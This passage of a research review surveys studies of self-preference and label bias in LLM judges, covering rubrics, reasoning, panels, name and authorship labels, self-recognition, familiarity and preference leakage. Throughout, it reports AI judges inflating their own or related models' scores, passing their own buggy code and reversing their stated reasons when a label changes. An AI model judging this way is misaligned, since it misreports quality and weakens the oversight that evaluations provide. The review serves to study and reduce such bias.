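A later Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 5, had a positive rank bias in the medical study, so either the models changed or the two methods measure different things. Yang and colleagues' method also has a problem that Stelmakh and colleagues identified at the web search conference. Two answers with the same noisy score need not be equally good, and the two benchmark models agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.66). Some judges that seemed biased against their own answers may have correctly judged those answers to be worse. However, three human experts agreed with about 80% of the automated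 equal-or-unequal labels on deliberately difficult cases.

### Rubrics and reference answers

Ansari and colleagues found practically the same bias with and without a rubric, though a rubric ought to leave a judge less room to apply its own taste. When they removed theirs and asked for a ranking by overall quality alone on 100 questions, the average bias was +1.26 places.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a computer program can check, such as whether a reply contains a comma or whether a piece of code passes a certain test. The judges had to decide by reading whether an answer met each criterion. The researchers measured how often each judge marked a failed criterion as passed, then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no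 self-preference.

On simple instructions, nearly all of the twelve judges had ratios slightly above 1, but only two were significantly above it. On code, most judges were significantly above 1, and OpenAI's GPT-5 had a ratio of 20. That ratio is so large partly because GPT-5 was correct in 97% of all its verdicts and rarely passed faulty code it hadn't written, so a few mistakes about its own code were enough to raise the ratio sharply.

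GPT-5's failures might be harder to spot than other models' failures, which is a version of Roytburg and colleagues' objection. Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped answers by how often all twelve judges had misjudged them. Within the groups, GPT-5's ratio fell but stayed between 7 and 15 wherever there was enough data to calculate it. This rules out the explanation that the code is hard for judges in general, but not that it is hard for GPT-5 in particular. Even without favoring its own answers, GPT-5 could miss a bug because of the same misunderstanding that caused it to write the bug, as human programmers can when they check their own work.

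When criteria are subjective, self-preference can change benchmark scores enough to matter. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by people, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points out of 100 more than a majority vote of five models did, after adjusting for its general leniency. Gemma 3 4B, one of the two smallest judges, gave itself 11 points more. Judges favored their own answers more on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on criteria about accuracy.

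The format of the judgment affects self-preference more clearly than the presence of criteria does. Pombal and colleagues found much more self-preference when judges chose between two answers than when they checked or scored one answer at a time. Yang and colleagues kept the pairwise choice but asked for separate verdicts on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and let the majority decide. This cut self-preference by an average of 31.5% in the four most biased models they tried it on. The drop was 70% for LongCat-Flash-Chat, so it must have averaged less than a fifth for the other three.

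Reference answers, which helped GPT-4o-mini so much at checking long chains of reasoning, are an unreliable remedy for self-preference. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models that can read images write captions for 4,500 photographs and then score one another's captions, both with and without human-written reference captions. They measured how many standard deviations a model's score for its own captions was above the average judge's score for them, after adjusting for how high each judge tends to score. The result was above zero for all 12 models, with and without the reference captions.

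The human captions lowered some models' self-preference and raised that of others. GPT-4o's fell from 1.08 to 0.55, while that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 1.84 to 2.64. The measure shows how unusual the model's own verdict is among the twelve, so a small difference in points can produce a high figure if the other judges agree closely. Still, nothing in these results suggests that adding references would reliably help.

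### Reasoning before the verdict

Chen, Wei and colleagues reported that judges showed less harmful self-preference when they wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and less still when they were models trained to reason at length. The effect was strongest in mathematics and code, where a judge that reworks the problem may find its own error.

Roytburg and colleagues repeated this with their control and called the evidence limited and inconsistent. Their results look somewhat better for reasoning than that. In eleven of fifteen comparisons (five judges on three tasks), the judge's excess preference for its own wrong answer was smaller with reasoning than without. All five judges improved on the factual questions. In mathematics three got worse, and one of them, Qwen2.5-14B, went from a slight preference for other models' wrong answers to an 18-point preference for its own. The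 two conditions covered different numbers of questions, so none of this is conclusive.

Other studies found less benefit from reasoning. Pombal and colleagues found that raising the reasoning effort did not reduce self-preference on simple instructions. Yang and colleagues found that asking judges to explain themselves first sometimes increased it slightly. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested two reasoning models built from Qwen2.5-32B, and both chose their own answers more often than a panel of other models chose those same answers. For one, the gap was 4.8 points, compared with 2.6 for the ordinary version. Reasoning may well help a judge find mistakes it can check, which would explain why the best results came from tasks with checkable answers, but it gives a judge no reason to change its mind about a matter of taste.

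### Panels of judges

Using several judges from different companies has the most consistent support. Pombal and colleagues combined the verdicts of five models from five families by majority vote. The panel was at least as accurate as its members and showed less self-preference, though some remained. Including good judges mattered more than including many families. Discarding criteria on which the judges disagreed reduced self-preference further, but those criteria may be the ones that are hard to judge.

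Koyama and colleagues built a panel of five image-reading models and weighted their scores to match human ratings on a separate set of captions. Individually, the five models had self-preference figures between 1.05 and 3.03. The panel's preference for each model's captions was between −0.90 and 0.67. The panel agreed with human ratings about as well as the best single judge, slightly better on one benchmark and slightly worse on another. As in the medical study, they also found preferences between related models. An early LLaVA model favoured its successors, which had reused parts of its training material. A panel of related models would share such preferences, and averaging would not remove them.

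Even a varied panel only dilutes a strong bias. In the medical study, GPT-5.6 Sol's preference for its own answers was nearly three places, and even with eight judges its own vote improved its average rank from 4.7 to 4.3, putting it fourth overall, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 at 4.4. If no model's verdict on its own answers had counted, Sonnet would have been fourth, at 4.5, and Sol fifth. Leaving out those verdicts requires no further judging when the panel has already ranked every answer. Sol would still benefit from the verdicts of Terra, a model from the same family, so a careful developer would also exclude judges' verdicts on models in their own family.

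## Putting different names on the same text

The medical study compared its judges with one another, so it would have missed any reaction to a model's name that all eight shared. To detect a shared reaction, researchers keep the text fixed and change only the source label. Suppose a judge gives an essay 6 with no label, 6.5 when it is labelled as Claude's, and 5.5 when it is labelled as Gemini's. Since the essay is the same each time, the labels must have caused the one-point gap. The unlabelled score shows that the Claude label raised the mark and the Gemini label lowered it.

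LLM judges suit this design better than people do. Someone who has read an essay can't read it again as if it were new, so researchers usually show each label to a different group of people. But they can send an LLM the same essay hundreds of times under each label, in separate requests, and average out the random variation in its scores.

The design doesn't show whether the judge was wrong to react to the label. Researchers attach the labels at random, but the judge doesn't know that, and if the labels were true, the same reaction might be accurate statistical discrimination.

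### "Your own selection"

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also removed writing style from the test, by having models judge lists instead of prose. Ten models each made 30 lists by picking 20 items from a pool of 200 one-sentence story constraints, which described events, characters, settings or styles. The same models then scored all 300 lists from 1 to 7 on four criteria, including originality and coherence. Because the models only chose from ready-made sentences, no list carried any model's writing style, but the choices still differed by model. A simple program that compared each list with the most similar others identified which model had made it 51% of the time, against 10% by chance.

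With no labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own lists higher scores on average, and Kimi K2.6 gave its own 1.09 points more than the other lists. But nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's lists among the best, so Chae and colleagues adjusted for how harsh each judge was and how good each model's lists were. That left an average self-preference of 0.18 points, which fell to 0.003 when they dropped Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, two judges that had given nearly everything the same marks. Such a judge seems to favour its own lists whenever other judges rate them low, much like the guessing judge in Roytburg and colleagues' objection.

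Because dropping judges can affect the result, the researchers also analysed all ten, letting each have its own degree of self-preference. The average was again indistinguishable from zero, but the judges varied considerably around it, with a standard deviation of about half a point. Some judges may therefore still have favoured their own lists, and others may have marked theirs down.

For the labelled test, the researchers found 40 pairs of lists for each judge. Each pair had one list by the judge and one by another model, and the judge had scored the two almost equally without labels. The judge then scored every list separately, once labelled "your own selection" and once labelled "another language model". The table gives the average scores.

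| Who really made the list | Label: "your own selection" | Label: "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the average score by about 0.4 points, and the true source made no detectable difference. The label's effect varied by criterion, from 0.29 points for coherence to 0.57 for how closely the constraints depended on one another.

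All ten judges scored lists higher when they were labelled as the judge's own than when they were labelled as the work of "another language model". Compared with their unlabelled scores, six judges raised their "own" lists and lowered the "other" lists. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their "own", by 0.28 and 0.44 points. GPT-5.5 only lowered the "other" lists, by 0.34, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered both. Some of the lowering may have little to do with rivals, because judges also learn from the words "another language model" that a machine made the list.

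Chae and colleagues repeated the test on 90 research proposals, after a separate model had rewritten them all in a uniform style. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. As a share of the scale, that is about a third of the effect on the story lists. Scores for novelty and excitement also rose, but scores for feasibility fell by 0.12, so the label did not make judges more generous on every criterion.

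### A model's name as a reputation

When the labels are real model names, a Claude judge that gives higher scores to text labelled "Claude" may be favouring itself or a model with a good reputation. If judges favour themselves, each should raise the score of its own name, whereas if they respond to reputation, they should all raise the score of the same name.

In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 write short blog posts on ten titles and then vote for the best. The researchers showed the judges no names, the true names or rearranged names. Adding the true names raised Claude's share of the vote by 13 percentage points with Claude as judge, 11 with ChatGPT and 15 with Gemini. Claude reacted to its own name no more strongly than the other judges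 did, which suggests that its reputation, rather than self-preference, explains the gain. Gemini's share fell to zero with Claude as judge and about 1% with ChatGPT, and Gemini gave its own posts only 11%.

Changing the names on the posts reversed rankings. Claude gave its own posts 47% of its votes when they had no labels and 18% when they carried Gemini's name, while ChatGPT's posts rose to 56% under Claude's name. Ratings of coherence, informativeness and conciseness changed much less, by at most 12 points out of 100.

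The experiment used only 30 posts, and some of its figures conflict. The paper gives Gemini's unlabelled vote for its own posts as 45.3% in one place and 12% in another. The direction of the name effects is therefore easier to believe than their size.

A newer test found much smaller average effects. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026), the economist Sergey Popov asked three LLMs to mark the writing in four of his own unpublished texts from 0 to 10. The filename was either plain or named Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as the source. Each LLM marked every combination of text and filename 152 times. The table shows how much the names changed the marks.

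| Judge | AI name, compared with "Sergey" or no name | Own family's name, compared with rivals' | Own family's name, range across the four texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.09 | −0.04 | −0.14 to +0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.12 | −0.10 | −0.56 to +0.75 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.20 | +0.05 | +0.03 to +0.07 |

Only Gemini favoured its own family's name on average, and only slightly. The last column matters more to anyone relying on a single verdict. Claude's average was −0.10 because a bonus of three-quarters of a point on one text largely offset penalties of about half a point on two others. An audit that reported only the average would have found almost no effect. Claude's average marks for the four texts spanned 1.9 points, so a filename could change which of two similar texts scored higher.

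The effect also depended on how the text reached the judge. The service Popov used strips filenames, so he wrote them into the prompt. Claude then gave one text 3.56 with no name and 4.25 with the name of its own model family. When Popov had another Claude model pass the text to the judge, the marks were 5.57 without the name and 5.58 with it. When he uploaded the text as a file, the named version scored lower. This check covered only one text and one judge, but it suggests developers can't assume a label effect measured in one set-up will hold in another.

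### Human, machine and national labels

Many judges react to whether a text is said to be by a person or a machine. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) used the French writer Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one anecdote in 99 styles. They took 30 of the retellings in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. 556 people and 13 LLMs chose which version better matched the intended style. In a second experiment, 14 LLMs compared Queneau's versions with rewrites by each of the 14. The table shows how often judges chose the AI-written version.

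| Labels | People | 13 LLMs, GPT-4's rewrites | 14 LLMs, all 14 models' rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 49% | 55% |
| Correct | 48% | 30% | 40% |
| Swapped | 62% | 64% | 66% |

Swapping the correct labels shifted people's choices by 14 points and those of the first group of LLMs by 34. The original labels named Queneau and GPT-4, so respect for a famous author could explain some of this shift. But the effect was about as large when the labels said only "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and when they credited "an award-winning AI".

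One of the exercises forbids the letter e, and GPT-4's version broke the rule nine times. The LLMs still chose it 64% of the time when the label credited it to a human, compared with 29% under the correct label. People chose it less often when it was credited to a human, 18% of the time compared with 39% under the correct label, though only about 30 people saw it under each label.

The LLMs in the second experiment also explained their choices. Swapping the labels changed the choice in about a third of 5,846 comparisons, and in 96% of those the LLM also reversed at least one argument. Claude Sonnet 4 praised the invented alien words in Queneau's science-fiction version when it carried his name, but called them excessive when it carried GPT-4's. The LLMs wrote each explanation after choosing, so a developer can't use a sensible-sounding explanation to rule out an effect of the label.

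Haverals and Martin conclude that LLMs amplify a human bias, but older evidence makes that less certain. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) asked paid online workers to compare human and AI versions of encyclopaedia introductions, news summaries and persuasive paragraphs. Swapping the labels cut the share who preferred the human-written text by 32 to 37 points, about as much as the LLMs' preferences shifted in the literary test. The tasks and participants differed, so neither study settles whether people or LLMs generally react more strongly to labels.

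Labels can also change what a judge thinks it is judging. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four LLMs write 4,800 statements on 24 contested topics, then rate their agreement with each one under ten source conditions. With no source given, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of judge and writer. Attributing a statement to "a person from China" lowered agreement for all four judges. The drop was largest for DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, at about 6 points overall and 24 on international politics.

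DeepSeek rated a statement that Taiwan is a sovereign state at 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to a person from China, explaining that a Chinese person should not hold that view. Grok 2's rating of a statement supporting universal public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the supposed author was American. These ratings seem to reflect whether the opinion suited the supposed author rather than whether the judge agreed with it. This is different from thinking less of Chinese or American authors, but it distorts the rating just as much.

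Other labels mattered less. Calling the author an LLM instead of a person changed average agreement by less than a point. Three of the four judges agreed less with statements when told they had written them, the opposite of what Chae and colleagues found. The two studies used different models and different tasks (agreeing with political claims and scoring a list of story ideas), and the direction of a self-label effect probably depends on both.

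### Author names on papers that LLMs review

Some journals and conferences now use LLMs in reviewing, so researchers have tested whether author names sway LLMs as they do human referees. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini act as editor and reviewer for ten papers published in the journal PNAS. They attached 40 invented names and four real universities to the papers: Harvard, Stanford and two little-known public universities nearby. They ran each combination of paper, name and university 50 times for each of five questions, for a total of about 400,000 responses.

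The editor scored papers credited to the less prestigious universities about 1% lower for quality, and the reviewer scored them 0.6% lower. The reviewer recommended rejecting 7.2% of them, compared with a base rate of 6.7%. The names' apparent sex and race changed scores by 0.3% or less, although women at the less prestigious universities faced an extra penalty relative to men.

These effects are far smaller than those in the human trials. Going from 6.7% to 7.2% multiplies the odds of rejection by about 1.08. At the web search conference, a top-50 university multiplied the odds of a positive score by 1.58, though real differences in quality may have inflated that figure. A Nobel laureate's name cut rejections by about 26 percentage points. But the comparison probably makes the model look less biased than it is. All ten papers had already passed review at a selective journal, so few were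 close enough to rejection for a name to change the verdict. Howell and colleagues expect larger effects on weaker papers.

Showing an author lowered the reviewer's rejection rate by 1.7 points, more than the gap between the universities. On these estimates, a paper did better even with an author at an obscure university than with no author. Human referees at the American Economic Review and Functional Ecology were also harsher on papers without names. But the unnamed condition had only 500 responses per question, and with a rejection rate near 8%, chance could easily shift that rate by a point.

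The model could not detect that the text was identical, and may have inferred quality from the university. Howell and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that, because the text was identical, the university carried no information and any reaction to it was bias. Their better evidence concerns whether such inferences are accurate. When they asked a related model to invent CVs for the same authors, it gave tenure far more often to those at the prestigious universities, although tenure is more common at less research-intensive ones. If GPT-4o-mini makes similar errors, its inferences from a university's name are based on false assumptions.

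A study of economics papers found a similar result with more models. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, credited 330 papers to leading economists, to invented people or to one of six universities, and compared their ratings with those of anonymous versions. Three of the four LLMs favoured well-known authors, and at least three favoured elite universities such as MIT. In a larger set of papers without names, the same models gave higher ratings to those from better-ranked journals, so they could detect some signs of quality from the text alone. Sajeva and Merialdo (2026), in *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, found that scores for abstracts shifted when they attached invented CVs or the names of famous researchers.

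### What removing the label achieves

If a judge never receives a label, two copies of a text that differ only in their labels become the same input, so the label can't affect the judgment. Howell and colleagues point out that a developer can verify that the label is hidden by reading exactly what the model receives, whereas a journal can't check what a human referee already knows. They also cite audits in which instructions to be fair reduced bias only superficially or unstably, which supports removing names from a judge's input over telling it to ignore them.

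Evaluators have to remove names from everything the judge sees, including filenames, and Popov recommends scrambling metadata before the evaluation. They also have to do this for every text in a comparison, because a text without a name can lose to an equally good one with a person's name on it. In Popov's first test, all three judges gave higher marks to a document "from Sergey" than to one with no name.

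Hiding names does not remove preferences that come from the text itself. Popov's second test used 90 texts written by models from the judges' own families. With no names shown, GPT-6.1 Sol marked its own family's texts 0.34 points higher than its other marks predicted, and Gemini 4 Argon 0.55 points higher, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 marked its own family's 0.28 points lower. Putting the family's true name on those texts, instead of a rival's, added 0.16 points for Gemini and 0.02 for the other two, so hiding names would have removed the smaller part of these judges' self-preference.

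Putting a different name on a text does not stop a judge from recognising it if the judge has seen it before. When Howell and colleagues first removed the authors' names from the ten papers in their study, GPT-4o-mini could still identify who had written six of them, because earlier versions or press coverage had been in its training data. It stopped only after the researchers altered the titles and abstracts.

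## What a judge can recognise when names are removed

GPT-4o-mini had memorised who wrote some of the PNAS papers, but LLM judges mostly compare new text, so they can't have memorised who wrote it. They can still find clues to an unlabelled answer's source in its wording, its formatting, how predictable it is to them, and the position it takes.

### Traces of the model in the text

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 10,000 answers from each of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek) and trained a program to tell them apart. It identified the right chatbot for 97.1% of new answers, against 20% for guessing. Shuffling the words within each answer barely lowered the accuracy, so word choice alone provides much of the evidence. Using only the first token still gave about 50% accuracy, since some models tend to open with a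 word like "Certainly!".

Formatting, such as lists and bold text, helped moderately in identifying which model wrote an answer. The content also helped, since a classifier could still identify the source more than 90% of the time after another LLM had rephrased or translated every answer. For example, ChatGPT tends to explain in detail, while Claude tends to answer briefly. Models from one family are harder to tell apart, but the researchers could still distinguish four sizes of Qwen2.5 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

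These results show that a text contains evidence of who wrote it. A judge hasn't studied 10,000 labelled examples from each rival, so it may not be able to use that evidence.

### Self-recognition

Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell its own output from others' without a label. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested it with summaries that GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and people wrote of 2,000 news articles. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time when shown two summaries and asked which was its own. Llama 2 could pick out its own summary only when a person had written the other one. GPT-4 nearly always denied having written a summary when it was shown only one.

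Panickssery and colleagues suspected that judges prefer their own text because they recognise it. They trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 further on 500 recognition examples, which raised recognition accuracy above 90%. The better a version recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, fell on the same line, which the researchers took as evidence that the extra training had not distorted the result. But recognition and preference would also be correlated if both depended on something else, such as which summary looked better.

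Other researchers found little self-recognition. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 test by Davidson and colleagues in which models asked to find their own answer picked whichever seemed best. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to identify which of the ten had written each of 1,000 short texts and 1,000 longer ones. The models were right between 10% and 11% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. For the longer texts, 97.7% of the guesses named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written only 40% of the texts.

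When Bai and colleagues instead asked models for a yes or no, most usually said no, even about their own texts. GPT-5 wrote in its reasoning that claiming authorship without certainty "isn't a good idea". This form of question therefore partly measures how cautious a model is about claiming credit.

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, attribute much of the disagreement to how researchers asked the question. They tested 21 models on summaries, conversation, safety questions and code. Models generally did better when comparing two texts than when judging one, and their accuracy varied widely between kinds of text.

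The researchers also confirmed Davidson's finding that models tend to claim the better text as their own. They measured each model's strength by its rating on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a website where people vote between the answers of two unnamed models. Models were almost perfectly accurate against much weaker rivals and did worse than chance against stronger ones. A model that always claimed the better answer would produce this pattern even if it couldn't recognise its own writing.

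Some recognition seems to remain after allowing for differences in the models' strength. When comparing two texts, 21 of 23 model configurations had an estimated accuracy above 50% against a rival of equal rating, and for 17 of them the whole 95% range was above 50%. Models with equal ratings can still give answers of different quality to a particular question, so some of this advantage could come from quality.

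St. Amand and colleagues also found better evidence that recognition can change how a model ranks answers. They trained three models to pick out their own text, then had them rank answers to general requests. In the most favourable condition, GPT-OSS 20B moved its own answers up 0.76 places and Qwen 3.0 30B moved its own up 0.45, while Llama 3.1 8B usually moved its own down. When they trained GPT-OSS to identify Qwen's text as its own, it moved Qwen's answers up 1.14 places.

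Training a model to claim a text as its own can make it rank that text higher. But the training may simply have taught the models to select a certain kind of text whatever the question, in which case beliefs about authorship played no part. Developers don't normally train judges this way, though St. Amand and colleagues suggest that models might acquire the skill by accident from related training.

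### Familiar text

A judge could favour its own answers without recognising them if it favours any text that resembles what it would have written. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a model to predict, and it is usually low for the model's own text. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared the choices of eight models with people's votes on Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 agreed with voters 94.5% of the time when they had preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they had preferred the other answer.

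Wataoka and colleagues could measure perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a model, for six of the judges. Most of the six favoured the less surprising answer, and four did so more strongly than people. For four of the six, the pattern was about the same whether or not one of the answers was the judge's own. The researchers concluded that self-preference is probably a preference for familiar text. However, they couldn't obtain perplexity for GPT-4, the model with the largest self-preference, so their explanation is based on weaker models.

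In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) partly support the explanation. They had judges from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compare the families' answers to 194 prompts. No judge saw its own output, but each saw answers from another model in its family. Each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from that family's judge than from the other three. The tokens in those answers were also about twice as probable, on average, to the judge from the same family.

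When Awuni and colleagues added this predictability to their statistical model, the estimated effect of belonging to the same family fell by 61%. The remaining effect was still statistically significant. They warn against reading the 61% as the share caused by familiarity, because something else could make an answer both predictable and good in the judge's view. They measured predictability only on the first 400 characters of each answer.

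The order of the answers mattered more than the family. In 55% of pairs, swapping the order changed the winner. Awuni and colleagues counted those pairs as ties, which removes the effect of order but also hides any family preference in them. Among the pairs where order made no difference, the average family advantage was 21 points instead of 6.7, though the steadier judges are overrepresented in that subset.

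Other results suggest that familiarity is only part of the explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared judges' choices between answers in different languages and found that those choices had a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 with perplexity. One judge still leaned towards English over Chinese when the difference in perplexity was the same. Chae and colleagues argue that each judge's own lists of story ideas should have been the most familiar to it, yet they found no self-preference on average. Familiarity also can't explain why the same list scored higher when it was labelled "your own selection".

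Stronger models may respond more to their own text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured how uncertain models were about each next word as they processed answers from various models. Five models were each less uncertain on their own text than on any other model's. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and largest at about 70 billion.

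### Rewriting the answers

If a judge recognises its own answers by their style, developers could try to hide who wrote them by rewriting them. Mahbub and Feng (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, using multiple-choice questions about passages averaging 4,200 words. Five models each chose an option and gave a short reason. Mahbub and Feng kept only pairs of answers in which exactly one was correct, and counted a verdict only if the judge repeated it with the answers in the opposite order.

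The researchers concentrated on harmful self-preference, where the judge's own answer is the wrong one, and found a correlation of 0.63 between the answer a judge said it had written and the answer it preferred. This doesn't show that recognition caused the preference. A judge that thinks its wrong answer is right will prefer it, and may then say it wrote that answer because it looks like the better one.

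Mahbub and Feng next had another model replace two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. Judges then recognised their own answers less often and chose the correct rival answer more often. The table shows the results for four additional judges, for which the paper gives exact figures.

| Judge | Chose the correct rival answer, original | Same, two words replaced | Recognised own answer, original | Same, two words replaced |
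|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 27% | 34% | 8% | 7% |
| Kimi K2 | 29% | 32% | 67% | 66% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28% | 31% | 76% | 73% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 61% | 64% | 46% | 43% |

The gains are consistent but small, and three of the four judges still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. Mistral Small recognised its own answers least often and wrongly preferred them most often, so recognition can hardly explain its choices.

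Replacing words might have made the answers worse, but 30 human raters saw no difference in quality. Judges also reacted less to the replacements when neither answer was their own. That comparison may be uneven because, in the harmful cases, the judge had got the question wrong, so it was probably less sure and easier to sway than a judge with no answer in the pair.

The method would also be an odd way to blind a real evaluation, because Mahbub and Feng altered only the judge's own answer. They did not test what happens when both answers are rewritten.

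They then tried to remove differences in style by having the judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's words. Recognition and harmful self-preference both rose. With no difference in style left, the judges seem to have picked the answer they agreed with and claimed it as theirs. A reader had suggested something similar in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's summary of *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. Judges might also paraphrase arguments less convincingly when they disagree with them, which would have the same effect.

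To test whether judges prefer their own writing or their own opinion, Mahbub and Feng swapped the reasons given for the two options, so that the judge's original wrong option came with the rival's reason and the rival's correct option came with the judge's. The three stronger judges moved towards the correct option, which had their own reasoning, while the two weaker ones moved towards their original wrong option. Mahbub and Feng conclude that strong models favour their own writing even over their own opinion.

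A simpler explanation for the result is that all five judges followed the better argument. Strong models probably write more persuasive reasons than their rivals, and weak models less persuasive ones, so each group would have moved as it did even if it ignored style. Mahbub and Feng acknowledge that they did not control for persuasiveness.

They also repeated the rewriting test on short programs by two Llama models. A third model restyled the code without changing what it did, and the researchers checked that each program still gave the same results. Across two judges and six rivals, accuracy in the harmful cases rose in eight of the twelve comparisons and stayed the same in four, while recognition fell in only seven. The largest improvement was in Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy against GPT-3.5 Turbo, which rose from 23% to 55% while its recognition rate stayed at about 14%. That comparison may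 include as few as 22 cases, judging by the percentages, and it provides no evidence that the restyling worked by hiding the author.

### The same questions with a control for uncertainty

Roytburg and colleagues included these reading questions among the experiments they repeated with their control, which subtracts a judge's votes for other models' wrong answers. They tested three of Mahbub and Feng's five judges.

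| Judge | Votes for own wrong answer | Excess over another model's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.0% | −6.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.5% | −7.6 points |
| Llama-4-Scout | 35.3% | +6.5 points |

The two small judges voted for other models' wrong answers more often than for their own. Llama-4-Scout's preference for itself remained statistically significant but fell to less than a fifth of the original figure. Much of its apparent self-preference therefore came from difficulty with the questions.

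This fits part of the original study, since Mahbub and Feng had found harmful self-preference only in their three larger models, including Llama-4-Scout. Roytburg and colleagues did not test the other two, Llama-4-Maverick and DeepSeek-V3, as judges of these questions, though DeepSeek-V3 had lost the most accuracy in the harmful cases. The evidence for a real self-preference among strong models on this task is therefore one modest result, with the other two models still unresolved.

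The finding about rewriting holds up better, because it compares the same answers before and after a change. Small wording changes can alter a judge's verdict, and matching the style of two answers does not make the judge neutral between them. Rewriting cannot hide which option an answer chose without destroying the answer. As Mahbub and Feng point out, removing self-preference completely would mean separating a judge's verdicts from its beliefs about what is correct.

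### Models that learned from the judge

Developers often train new models on text written by stronger ones, and the new models can inherit some of the stronger models' habits. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges favour models trained on the judges' own answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the trained copies against one another.

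The preference leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds its average win rate across the two teachers as judges. Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student in 62.5% of comparisons when GPT-4o is the judge, and in 37.5% when Gemini is. The average is 50%, and 62.5% is a quarter higher, so the score is 25%.

| Teachers, who are also the judges | Students based on Mistral-7B | Students based on Qwen-2.5-14B |
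|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The scores near zero don't prove that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were unbiased. Like Answer Rank Bias, this score would not detect a preference that both judges share. All the high scores involve Gemini, which may simply have had different standards from the other two.

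A judge's preference for its student's text grew with the share of the judge's text in the student's training data, and it was strongest on subjective questions. Li and colleagues also found that judges had trouble detecting which models were their students, so a judge can apparently favour its student's text without recognising where it came from. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) describes a related preference for models that make mistakes similar to the judge's. Excluding a model from the panel that judges its own work would not remove either preference, and developers rarely disclose what text they trained on.

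### AI writing against human writing

The preference can extend to AI text in general. In *AI AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) gave eight models two unlabelled advertisements for the same product, one written by a person and one by an LLM, and asked which product to choose. Seven of the eight chose the product in GPT-4's advertisement between 83% and 95% of the time. Human research assistants preferred GPT-4's version 28% of the time. The gap was smaller for scientific abstracts because the assistants also preferred GPT-4's versions, 60% of the time, a result that Laurito and colleagues considered inconclusive.

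These models are old, and the human comparison was small. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, found a similar difference with newer stories. Human raters and an LLM judge scored 100 short stories by people and 100 by five LLMs on eleven qualities, without knowing the source. The human raters scored the AI stories significantly higher on authenticity and elaboration, and saw no clear difference on the other nine qualities. The LLM judge scored the AI stories higher on all eleven, and gave every AI story full marks on six.

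So many scores were at the maximum that the averages may understate the judge's preference. On overall creativity, for example, both the people and the LLM rated the AI stories only about a tenth of a point higher out of five. In Haverals and Martin's literary test, LLMs chose unlabelled AI rewrites only about half the time, which suggests that the preference also depends on the writing and the task.

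### Leaderboards with unnamed models

People also judge unnamed models, most prominently on Arena, whose ratings St. Amand and colleagues used. According to *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), hiding the names keeps voters' feedback unbiased and makes the rankings much harder to manipulate.

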